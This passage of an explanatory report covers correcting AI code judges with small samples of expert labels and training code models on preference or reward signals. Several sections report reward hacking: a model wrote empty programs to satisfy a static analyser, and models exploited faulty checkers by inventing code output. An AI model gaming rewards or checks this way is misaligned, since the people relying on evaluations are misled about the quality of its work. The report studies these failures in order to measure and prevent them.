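| Maintainability | A maintainer of the project in question | Differences between maintainers, and strictness about finishing touches |
| Readability | Several people who would have to read the code | Real differences in taste |

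The first row has the thinnest evidence. The studies show clearly that generalists miss security flaws, but the direct evidence that specialists do better comes from two engineers and one piece of code. The case for maintainers is stronger because they decide what their projects accept. But their verdicts are predictions about how hard the code will be to change, and none of these studies followed the code to see whether they came true.

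The best use of a second reviewer also depends on which code quality is being judged. A second security specialist is most useful for looking where the first did not, since trying an attack can often settle a disagreement between them. With maintainers, a second opinion mainly helps readers decide how much weight to give the first.

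## Correcting an automated grader with a small sample of expert labels

A team with 10,000 generated patches can't pay an expert to review them all, but it can have an AI judge review every patch and an expert review a random 200. Comparing their labels on those 200 shows how far off the judge is on average, and the team can correct the judge's overall result by that amount. This gives a trustworthy estimate of how many patches are flawed, though it doesn't identify which ones.

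### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this correction into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, for scientists who have many predictions that are easy to produce and a few measurements that are hard to obtain. For a simple average, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

Suppose the judge grades N patches and an expert labels n patches chosen at random, with 1 for flawed and 0 for sound. Then

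estimate = judge's average over the N patches + average of (expert − judge) over the n labelled patches

variance = variance of (expert − judge) / n + variance of judge / N

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Because the labelled patches are a random sample, the correction is right on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

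When N is large, the precision depends almost entirely on how much the difference between the expert's and the judge's scores varies from patch to patch. If a judge rated every patch exactly two points too high, one expert label would be enough to correct it. Correcting a judge that is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient takes many more labels, even if its errors cancel out on average.

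### A weak judge and a strong judge

In this invented example, two judges grade the same 10,000 patches, and an expert labels the same 200:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patches flagged | 12% | 25% |
| Labelled patches that both flag | 18 | 45 |
| Flagged by the expert alone | 32 | 5 |
| Flagged by the judge alone | 6 | 5 |
| Corrected estimate | 25% | 25% |
| Standard error | 0.030 | 0.016 |
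| Labels needed for the same precision without the judge | 214 | about 700 |

The expert flags 50 of the 200 patches and the weak judge flags 24, so the correction is 26/200, or 13 percentage points. Adding it to the judge's 12% gives 25%. The difference between expert and judge is +1 on 32 patches, −1 on 6 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 38/200 − 0.13², or 0.173. The standard error is then

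√(0.173/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/10,000) = 0.030

and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 31%. The expert's labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or 0.031, which is hardly worse. All the weak judge's work was worth 14 extra labels.

The strong judge disagrees with the expert on only 10 patches, which makes the same 200 labels worth about 700.

In both cases, the corrected estimate equals the expert's 25%, because each judge flagged the same share of the sample as of the whole collection. The judge's verdicts change the estimate when those shares differ. If the strong judge had flagged 22% of the sample but 25% of all patches, the sample would probably have contained too few flawed patches by chance, and the method would have raised the expert's figure by 3 points.

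A few hundred random labels will therefore reveal any large average bias. Without them, the team with the weak judge would have reported 12%, less than half the estimated rate. But the labels greatly reduce the need for further labelling only if the judge is already good.

The correction also doesn't change the individual verdicts. Of the estimated 2,500 flawed patches, the weak judge flagged about 900. The other 1,600 are still unidentified among the 8,800 it passed.

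### How many labels a judge can save

With a poor enough judge, the basic method is worse than ignoring the judge. If a judge flagged patches by tossing a coin, its random errors would reduce the value of 200 labels to about 85. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, w:

estimate = expert's average + w × (judge's average over the N patches − judge's average over the n labelled patches)

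A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight is the covariance of the expert's and judge's verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. Covariance measures how far the two sets of verdicts rise and fall together. The best weight is 0.56 for the weak judge, which makes the 200 labels as informative as 243, and 0.85 for the strong judge, which makes them as informative as about 760.

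*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, with the best weight and many unlabelled items, the share of expert labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between judge and expert, which is 0.18 for the weak judge and 0.75 for the strong one. To estimate a rate of 25% to within 3 percentage points, a team would need about 800 labels without a judge, 665 with the weak judge and 210 with the strong one.

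An automated judge saves fewer expert labels when flaws are rare. The hypothetical judge from the discussion of false alarms catches 80% of flawed patches and wrongly flags 10% of the others. By Chen, Guo and Li's formula, it saves about half of the labels if half of the patches are flawed, but only about 20% if 5% are flawed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a yes-or-no judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In the patch example, if 5% of the patches are flawed, the judge must be right more than 95% of the time to save more than half of the labels.

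Dorner and colleagues saw larger savings in their experiments on general questions and conversations only when the best models judged much weaker ones. A judge of code might do better if recognising a flaw is easier than avoiding it, but a team should measure the correlation before relying on this.

An older alternative, the Rogan–Gladen method, works backwards from the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. For the weak judge, these are 36% and 4%, so

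estimate = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.36 − 0.04) = 25%

This gives the same answer, but dividing by a number as small as 0.32 magnifies any error in the two rates. The standard error is about 0.066, more than twice that of prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods for AI judges and proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller error in large samples.

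### Does the correction work in practice?

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six collections of machine translations that people had already rated in full. They hid most of the ratings, estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems, and checked whether the interval contained the true difference. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, from 20 to 200 labels.

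For one AI judge, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The intervals were narrow because the judge had rated so many translations, but many were centred on the wrong value. Corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone. Corrected intervals should also be reliable for code, because their reliability comes from the random sampling, but they may not be narrower than intervals based on expert labels alone, since that depends on how well the judge matches experts on code.

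Gao and colleagues also found that comparing two systems on different inputs, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the collection. A team comparing two coding models should therefore have the expert label both models' answers to the same tasks.

An evaluation should calculate a separate correction for each model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still misestimate a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points in either direction, and that this error can differ between models. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, a better model loses points whenever it gets something right that the judge gets wrong. The judge can then even rank the models in reverse order.

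### Mistakes that undo the correction

Some teams try to correct a judge for a bias they assume it has, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, on a collection of machine-written summaries, removing this preference made the judge worse at picking the best ones, because people's own scores also rose with length (a correlation of 0.79). Similarly, a judge that favours well-commented code may be biased or may share the experts' opinion, and a team can tell which only by checking the experts' labels.

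Another mistake is to use the same labels to improve the judge and to correct it. If a team rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit the 200 labelled patches, the judge will be more accurate on those patches than on the other 9,800, and the correction will be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the judge is independent of the labels. When the judge has to be trained on the labels, Zrnic and Candès (*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) train several versions, each without some of the labels, and test each version on the labels left out of its training. This gives more precise results than permanently setting some labels aside for training.

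Using a model's labels in place of missing expert labels can also make agreement figures misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in a test of code quality, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. Prediction-powered inference would have used the experts' 15 scores to correct an estimate based on the model's scores for all 54, although 15 labels would leave a wide margin of error.

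### Flaws too rare to meet by chance

Random sampling measures common problems well but often misses rare ones. If 2% of patches have a certain flaw, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. For a flaw in 0.5% of patches, which is 50 of the 10,000, the chance is only 39%. An expert would have to review about 600 patches to have a 95% chance of seeing one with that flaw, and might still not recognise it.

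Finding no flaws in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the other patches have none. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no flaws in n randomly chosen patches, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 200 patches, that is 1.5%, or 150 patches in 10,000.

The formula for the standard error also fails when the expert and the judge rarely disagree. If they agree on all 200 patches, the estimated variance of the correction is zero, even though 200 labels can't prove that the judge is never wrong. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that the usual test for a difference between two systems could give too many false positives when the labelled sample was small. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random reshuffling would produce, was more reliable.

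### Choosing patches by risk or disagreement

A team can find more flaws with the same number of labels by reviewing more of the patches that are likely to be flawed. For security, these include patches that handle file names, database commands or logins. Patches on which two graders disagree are also worth reviewing, because at least one grader must be wrong about each one.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patches are risky by these standards, and an expert reviews 100 from each group:

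| Group | Patches | Reviewed | Flawed | Patches that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 90 |

The expert found 32 flawed patches in 200, but this doesn't mean that 16% of all patches are flawed, since the team deliberately reviewed too many risky ones. Each group has to count according to its real size:

estimate = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

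A random sample of 200 patches would have included only about 10 flawed ones. Sampling by risk makes the estimate only slightly more precise (a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.015 for a random sample), so its main benefit is finding more flaws to learn from.

The expert still needs to review some patches from the ordinary group. The two flawed patches found there represent an estimated 180, and finding four instead would have raised the overall estimate to 6.6%. Sampling only patches on which graders disagree would also leave out flaws that every grader misses, like the 23 in the study by Yang and colleagues, because the graders agree on those patches.

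A team can also combine this with prediction-powered inference by correcting the judge separately in each group and then weighting the groups by size. This helps if the judge is reliable on ordinary patches but not on risky ones. The team has to choose patches at random within each group and record each one's chance of selection. If the expert picks patches that look interesting, the team can't calculate the weights.

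### Turning one finding into many checks

An expert's label on one patch can help to grade thousands of others if the team turns the reason for it into a check. Suppose a specialist reviews Version D of the file-reading function and discovers the `....//` trick that gets past it. The team can write a security test for this and for the two other routes to Ben's file:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", [
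    "../ben/notes.txt",
    "....//ben/notes.txt",
    "/srv/files/ben/notes.txt",
])
def test_cannot_read_bens_file(name):
    try:
        result = read_file("ana", name)
    except (PermissionError, FileNotFoundError):
        return
    assert result != b"ben's notes"
```

The test needs Ben's file to exist, and it also has to accept either error. The safe Version B treats `....` as an ordinary folder name, looks for it among Ana's files and reports that it doesn't exist. A test that accepted only `PermissionError` would fail Version B even though B is safe.

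This test covers only one task, whereas an analyser rule could report any program that tries to make a path safe by deleting `../`. The rule would sometimes flag code that also makes a proper check afterwards. The team could also add a question to the AI judge's rubric, such as "Does the code work out where the path leads before deciding whether to allow it?" The question applies in any programming language, but the judge may answer it wrongly.

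SecCodeBench-V2, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, uses tests to extend expert work. Security experts turned 98 past vulnerabilities from Alibaba's software into coding tasks with functional and security tests, and reviewed every test twice. Each case can be used in four ways, since a model can write or repair the code, with or without a security hint.

Similarly, *KNighter* (2025) uses a language model to turn past bug fixes into analyser rules that detect the same mistakes elsewhere. One such mistake involved a Linux function that reserves memory and returns a null pointer if it fails. Programmers had been forgetting to check for this since at least 2017, and at least six fixes had dealt with it. Existing analysers missed the problem because they had no record that the function could fail.

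*KNighter* tests each new rule on the old fixes to check that it distinguishes the faulty code from the repaired code. The rule for this mistake found three new vulnerabilities. The function appears more than 7,000 times in Linux, so having a language model read every use would have cost far more than running the rule.

The best evidence on reusing rubrics comes from a Google study of patches for bugs such as memory errors, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Three members of the team first judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using their own written requirements, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31). They then settled on a shared rubric for each bug, and three new people who used these rubrics reached a kappa of 0.66.

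For a larger test, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the bug report and the known fix to draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs. Two developers checked the drafts and had to change 44 of them. The same model then used the finished rubrics to judge 115 patches that had passed the test for their bug. The judge's kappa with three human raters was 0.57 on all the patches and 0.75 on the 70% where the raters agreed from the start. The raters' final verdict was that 35% of the patches the judge accepted were invalid.

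The raters were again members of the team and used the same rubrics as the judge, so a mistake in a rubric could have made both wrong. Each bug also had at most three patches, so writing the rubrics may have taken as long as reviewing the patches directly. Writing a rubric is worth the effort when many models attempt the same task.

All of these cases concern security flaws or other bugs. They suit this approach because a team can test whether a check works by running it on a flawed version and a repaired one, and because code that is wrong in one place is usually wrong elsewhere too. A complaint about taste is harder to reuse. If one reviewer says that a function has too many comments, a rule limiting comments would impose that opinion on code where other experts would disagree, and the team would have no agreed repaired version to test the rule on.

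Maintainability is somewhere in between. "Send every warning through `LOG_WARNING`" is a maintainer's preference, but it is easy to check and the whole project can follow it. Whether "Split this function up" is good advice depends on the function.

### Spending 200 labels

If a team only wants to know how common a problem is, it should label all 200 patches at random. If it also wants to improve its graders, it can divide the budget. For the security of 10,000 patches, a reasonable plan would be:

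1. Write down what counts as a flaw, and find a specialist who did not write the code. Hide the judge's verdicts from the specialist.
2. Have the specialist label 100 patches chosen at random. Keep these labels away from anyone who works on the graders.
3. Choose 80 more patches by risk and by disagreement between graders. Turn each flaw found into a test, an analyser rule or a rubric item, and confirm that the check rejects the flawed code and accepts a repaired version.
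4. Have a second specialist review 20 of the random patches that the first one considered sound. Any flaw found there means that the estimate is too low.
5. Run the improved graders on all 10,000 patches, combine their results into one verdict per patch, and correct the overall rate with the 100 random labels.

The order matters because the checks in step 3 come only from the 80 targeted patches, so the 100 random labels are still a fair test of the improved graders. With only 100 labels, the margin of error would be about 8 points for a judge like the weak one and 4 or 5 for one like the strong one. Once the team has used the random labels to improve the graders, it needs a new random sample for the next measurement.

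Readability needs a different plan, because one person's label is weak evidence of how readable a program is. It is better to have three people rate each of 66 randomly chosen programs and use their average as the label. The n in the formula is then 66, the number of programs, because three ratings of one program don't show how programs differ. Maintainability labels need to come from the project's own maintainers, and two of them should label some of the same patches so that the team can see how much they disagree.

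Several signs would show that the plan is failing:

- The corrected interval is about as wide as the one from the expert's labels alone. The judge is then adding almost nothing, and the team should improve it or stop paying for it.
- The correction differs sharply between models, languages or types of patch. One overall correction would then favour some of them unfairly, so each needs its own labels.
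- A new random sample gives a clearly different correction. The code or the judge has changed, and the old labels no longer apply.
- Many of the flaws turn up in the ordinary group. The team has misjudged what is risky, and its estimate depends on a handful of labels that each count for a lot.
- Nearly every flaw the specialist finds is of a new kind. The existing checks then cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and a falling number of alarms is no sign that the code is getting safer.

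## Training a code model on AI labels and a few expert corrections

The expert labels in the previous section corrected an estimate of how many existing patches were flawed. A team can also use expert labels to train a code model. Training benefits most from labels on code that the AI judge gets wrong, rather than on the randomly chosen patches that an estimate needs.

### From pairs of programs to a trained model

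The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model several thousand tasks and have it write two programs for each.
2. Ask an AI judge which program in each pair is better.
3. Have experts check a small share of the pairs and overrule the judge where it is wrong.
4. Train the model to write more code like the winners and less like the losers.

There are two common ways to do the training. One starts by training a reward model, which gives each program a score and uses the scores to predict the labels:

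probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that A wins is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. Reinforcement learning then rewards the code-writing model for programs with high scores.

The other way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the code-writing model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, it tries to reduce

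loss = −log S(β × (change in log-probability of the winner − change in log-probability of the loser))

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the changes are relative to the model before training, and β is a constant that the team chooses.

DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, which the model initially writes 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. The only label prefers the first answer to the second. If training changes the shares to 20%, 0% and 80%, the loss is zero. The model now usually writes the third answer, which nobody labelled and which could be insecure.

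### Random errors and systematic errors

A judge that makes random mistakes mainly slows training down. Suppose it rewards 80% of safe programs and 20% of unsafe ones. Safe code then earns the reward 60 percentage points more often, so training still pushes the model toward it. In general,

strength of the signal = share of good code rewarded − share of bad code rewarded

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. In experiments on code, rewarding bad programs did more harm than rejecting good ones, even when the reward signal was equally strong.

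Preference labels can also be noisy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, though performance fell quickly once the error rate passed 40%. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) changed the DPO loss so that random label errors cancel out on average.

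Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker designed to accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the code's output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The model did not learn to use a word habitually when it worked only half the time.

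An AI judge's bias can spread in the same way. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a small judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts ranked GPT-4's answers too highly. Both the verdicts and the written explanations contributed to the bias.

The training method affects how far a model can exploit such errors. With DPO on a fixed set of pairs, the only judge errors the model can learn are those in the pairs. A model trained against a reward model keeps writing new programs, so it can also find code that the reward model overrates, even if none of the pairs contain it.

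### Choosing 200 pairs to relabel

Suppose a team has 20,000 pairs, and in 500 of them the choice is between two ways of querying a database:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '{name}'")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

The first line allows SQL injection. The second prevents it by sending the visitor's text separately from the command. The judge prefers the unsafe program in 200 of these pairs (40%). For simplicity, we assume that all its other labels are right.

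A specialist has time to relabel 200 pairs. If the team picks them at random, about 5 will be database pairs, and the specialist will correct about 2 errors. If the team picks all 200 from the database pairs, the specialist will correct about 80.

| | No relabelling | 200 random pairs | 200 database pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| Database pairs labelled correctly | 300 | 302 | 380 |
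| Database pairs labelled wrongly | 200 | 198 | 120 |
| Accuracy over all 20,000 pairs | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The judge's high overall accuracy hides the problem on database code, where correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 100. The random labels raise this margin to 104 and the targeted ones to 260.

Even 80 corrections may not be enough if the errors are systematic. Suppose all 200 errors concern search pages, where the AI judge always picks the unsafe version because it looks tidier. A model trained on these labels could learn to write unsafe code on search pages and safe code elsewhere. After the specialist relabels 200 database pairs, 80 of the search-page labels are right but 120 are still wrong, so most of them still favour the unsafe version.

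But the specialist will also have noticed that every error involved a search page. The team can then relabel the other 120 pairs, or write a rule that finds them. It could also count each expert label four times, giving 320 votes for the safe version and 120 against.

This example is easy because the team already suspects that the judge is weak on database code and can find that code with a text search. Usually a team won't know where the judge is weak.

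### Letting a reward model find the mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find likely labelling mistakes automatically. An AI judge first labels every pair of answers, then a reward model trained on those labels scores both answers in each pair. If the labelled winner scores much higher than the loser, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the two scores are close, or the loser scores higher, the label is suspect.

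People relabel some of the suspect pairs, and the method automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. The next reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the AI labels that seem reliable. The process then repeats.

Xu and colleagues tested this on conversations and summaries, with GPT-4o as the first judge. People labelled 6% of the conversation pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The reward model then agreed with human preferences on 89.6% of new conversation pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o, and on 88.0% of new summary pairs, compared with 78.8%. The same number of randomly chosen human labels helped much less. On conversations, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large with targeted labels as with random ones, which implies that the random labels added only about one percentage point in total.

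They also used DPO to train models on the resulting labels. This table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each model's answers to those of the model before DPO:

| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

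The targeted mixture even beat a fully human-labelled set, perhaps because the method leaves out many doubtful pairs and human labels contain errors too.

How the method uses the human labels matters as much as which pairs it selects. In a separate test on conversations, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers counted each human label only once and kept the doubtful AI labels, accuracy was 75.8%, hardly better than with no human labels.

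These results may not carry over to code. The method looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern, so it should work best when the judge is inconsistent. If the judge always prefers the unsafe search page, the reward model will learn to score that page higher, and the wrong labels will look reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the most trusted labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the pairs. In a set of 20,000 pairs with 200 errors, a random check of 20 would have less than a one in five chance of including an error.

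Code also takes a long time to label. Labeling 6% of 20,000 pairs, or 1,200 pairs, would take 156 hours at 7.8 minutes each, the average time developers took on CodePrefBench.

Other methods try to get more from each expert decision. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to decide where experts should improve the written instructions for AI labellers, so that one decision can guide many later labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a group of AI judges is shown similar pairs already labelled by people when judging a new pair. A team could use the 80 corrected search pages as examples when relabelling the other 120. Unlike the reward-model method, this might correct a consistent error, provided an expert has found some examples of it. These methods were not designed specifically for code either.

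### Past commits as human judgement

Software projects already contain many expert decisions. When developers commit a change that replaces one piece of code with another, they presumably think the new version is better. Liu and colleagues, who built CodePrefBench, also used such commits to train a judge, with a method they call CodeFavor.

The process started with 22,469 Python commits. Llama3-70B explained each change, discarded the ones it considered trivial, and rewrote the old and new code as a clear pair. For each pair, it also wrote a task description and named the quality that had improved. This produced 20,641 pairs, each with the new version marked as better.

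The team made another 41,595 pairs without using commits. They had Llama3-70B criticise and revise programs written by the smaller Llama3-8B, then removed comments from these programs because a confident comment can make faulty code seem right. They also showed every pair in both orders to prevent position bias.

Training on this data improved the judges' accuracy by up to 28.8%, and the trained judges matched models six to nine times their size. Liu and colleagues tested how well these judges choose between programs, so their results don't show that a model trained on the judges' verdicts would write better code.

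The commits are also weaker evidence of expert opinion than they seem. A developer chose each change, but Llama3-70B labeled what the change had improved. A commit can also improve one quality and damage another. For example, an urgent security fix might add a confusing special case, so the label "better" would be correct for security but not for readability.

### When an AI judge defines readability

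In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) used an AI judge for all their labels. They collected 10,000 programming tasks and had four models, chosen at random from 14, answer each one. GPT-3.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities. These qualities, which did not include security, were following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability and style.

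CodeLlama-7B was trained first to imitate answers and then, with DPO, to prefer highly rated ones. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the trained model beat much larger ones, including CodeLlama-34B and WizardCoder-33B. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the improvement was smaller, though the model still beat CodeLlama-34B. Some of the improvement measured by GPT-3.5 may therefore reflect that judge's preferences, which the model had learned from GPT-3.5's labels. The model also passed more functional tests than it had before training.

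The instructions for rating readability could bias the labels toward code with more comments. They describe code with the lowest rating as having "little to no helpful comments" and code with the highest as having "comprehensive" ones. In one published example, GPT-3.5 called a program clear but rated it 2 out of 5, mainly because it had few comments. A model trained on such labels could learn to write more comments instead of clearer code. Experts often disagree about how many comments are best, so many of them would not see this as an improvement.

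### Imitating good code or comparing it with bad code

A team with labelled pairs doesn't have to use DPO. In supervised training, the model simply learns to imitate the winners. Yin and colleagues compared the two approaches on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used tools to label the pairs:

- For correctness, functional tests determined the winner.
- For security, the researchers inserted vulnerabilities into programs and used the clean versions as winners.
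- For code smells, they relied on Pylint, a static analyser for Python.
- For complexity, the winner was the program with the lowest cyclomatic complexity.

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Quality measured | Before training | Supervised | DPO | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in five attempts | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
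| Programs rated secure | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| Working programs without smells | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Working programs simpler than the reference | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |

Supervised training produced most of the improvement. Across all six models, DPO alone raised the security rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Yin and colleagues argue that supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate the winning answer, works well when that answer is clearly right, and that DPO helps more when a better answer may exist.

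The figures for smells and complexity count only working programs, but the security rate doesn't show whether the secure programs worked. Part of the jump in simplicity could come from code like the one-line parcel-cost function, which scores well but is hard to read. No person labelled these pairs or judged the results, so the study shows that training can improve the score a tool gives the code, but not that maintainers would prefer that code.

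### Rewarding security without breaking the code

Reinforcement learning makes it easy to reward the wrong thing. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) at first rewarded a model only for code in which their analyser found no flaws, and the model learned to write empty programs and comments.

They then combined two rewards:

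reward = α × (1 if the analyser finds no flaw, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of functional tests passed

If α is 0.5, the safe Version B of the file-reading function earns 1. Version A passes all its tests but is unsafe, so it earns 0.5 if the analyser detects the flaw. A function that stays safe by returning nothing for every request could also earn 0.5, but training still rewards better code than either of these. Code that doesn't run earns −1.

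With this reward, the researchers' 3- and 7-billion-parameter models did better than those trained with earlier methods on measures that combined function and quality. At 0.5 billion parameters, supervised training was slightly better on one of the two security benchmarks. The evaluation used the same kind of analyser as the training, so it could have missed flaws that the model had learned to hide. The maintainability reward covered only problems that the tool MyPy can detect in Python code, such as missing type annotations and mismatched types.

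Wu and colleagues, who trained the vulnerability judge described earlier, had no functional tests for their training tasks, so they compared each new program with the one the model wrote before training. Safe code earned a large bonus if its length and structure were similar, and lost points if it was much shorter. Under their formula, a safe program of normal length whose structure is 80% similar earns 7.6 points, an unsafe program of normal length earns 2, and an empty program loses 3.

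The following results are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on CyberSecEval, where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged function:

| Training method | Safe code | Function score | Safe and functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.0% |
| SafeCoder (supervised) | 67.9% | 39.4% | 24.3% |
| ProSec (preference pairs) | 69.3% | 25.7% | 16.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | 69.4% | 56.5% | 37.3% |

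All three methods made the code safer by about the same amount, but SafeCoder and ProSec reduced its functionality so much that they produced less code that was both safe and functional. A team that looked only at the first column would have seen no reason to prefer any of the three.

The gain was smaller on CWEval, which runs functional tests. The combined score rose by 1.4 percentage points for this model and by 3.9 for the 3-billion-parameter version, but fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama-7B. CWEval has 119 tasks, so 1.4 points corresponds to fewer than two tasks.

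The judge is weak, passing safe programs only about 25 percentage points more often than vulnerable ones, but it still helped. When Wu and colleagues removed its verdicts from the reward, the share of safe code fell by about 6 points.

### Rewarding the lines that matter

A vulnerability often depends on a few characters in a long program, so a single reward for the whole program gives the model little information about what to change. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model to mark the parts that made each program safe, and rewarded those parts directly.

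On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, the new method raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 28.9% to 38.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 26.9%. On the Python tasks, the new method raised the share from 45.0% to 54.2%, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 45.8%. The C and C++ percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would make the new method's gain there only five tasks. The teacher can also reward the wrong part of a program, such as a check that looks safe but isn't.

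*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) applies the same idea to preference pairs. The model first learns to explain the security risk and write a safe program. Preference training then concentrates on the parts that differ between the safe and unsafe programs. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the method reduced security issues by 19% to 40% and improved general code quality by 3% to 10%.

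Expert labels could be more useful if they identified the lines of code behind each preference. A specialist who prefers Version B to Version A can usually point to the lines that make B safe. This takes little extra time and gives the model much more specific information than "B is better".

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the number of expert corrections in a set of code pairs, train a model on each set, and measure security, maintainability and readability separately. The closest evidence comes from studies where targeted human labels improved training on conversations and summaries, and from studies where labels from tools and AI judges improved some measures of code. The claim that a few hundred expert corrections would improve a code model is an inference from both kinds of study.

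The inference is strongest for security, because a specialist can often confirm a correction by attacking the code, and the same mistake tends to appear in many pairs. But the security gains described here came from analysers, deliberately inserted flaws and AI judges, so we don't know how much a specialist would add.

The maintainability labels came from code smells, type checks and complexity, without input from a maintainer. A maintainer's corrections might teach a model things that those measures can't detect, such as a rule that every warning goes through `LOG_WARNING`. They might also teach it conventions that are useful only in one project.

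Testing such effects separately requires benchmarks that score each quality on its own. *Themis* (2026), which tests reward models in eight programming languages, scores security and correctness separately but combines readability and maintainability into one score.

A few expert corrections could most easily do harm when they concern readability. If one expert dislikes comments and relabels 200 pairs to match, the model may learn that expert's taste in place of the judge's. Counting each expert label four times would make this worse. Changing a label only when several people agree would reduce the risk.
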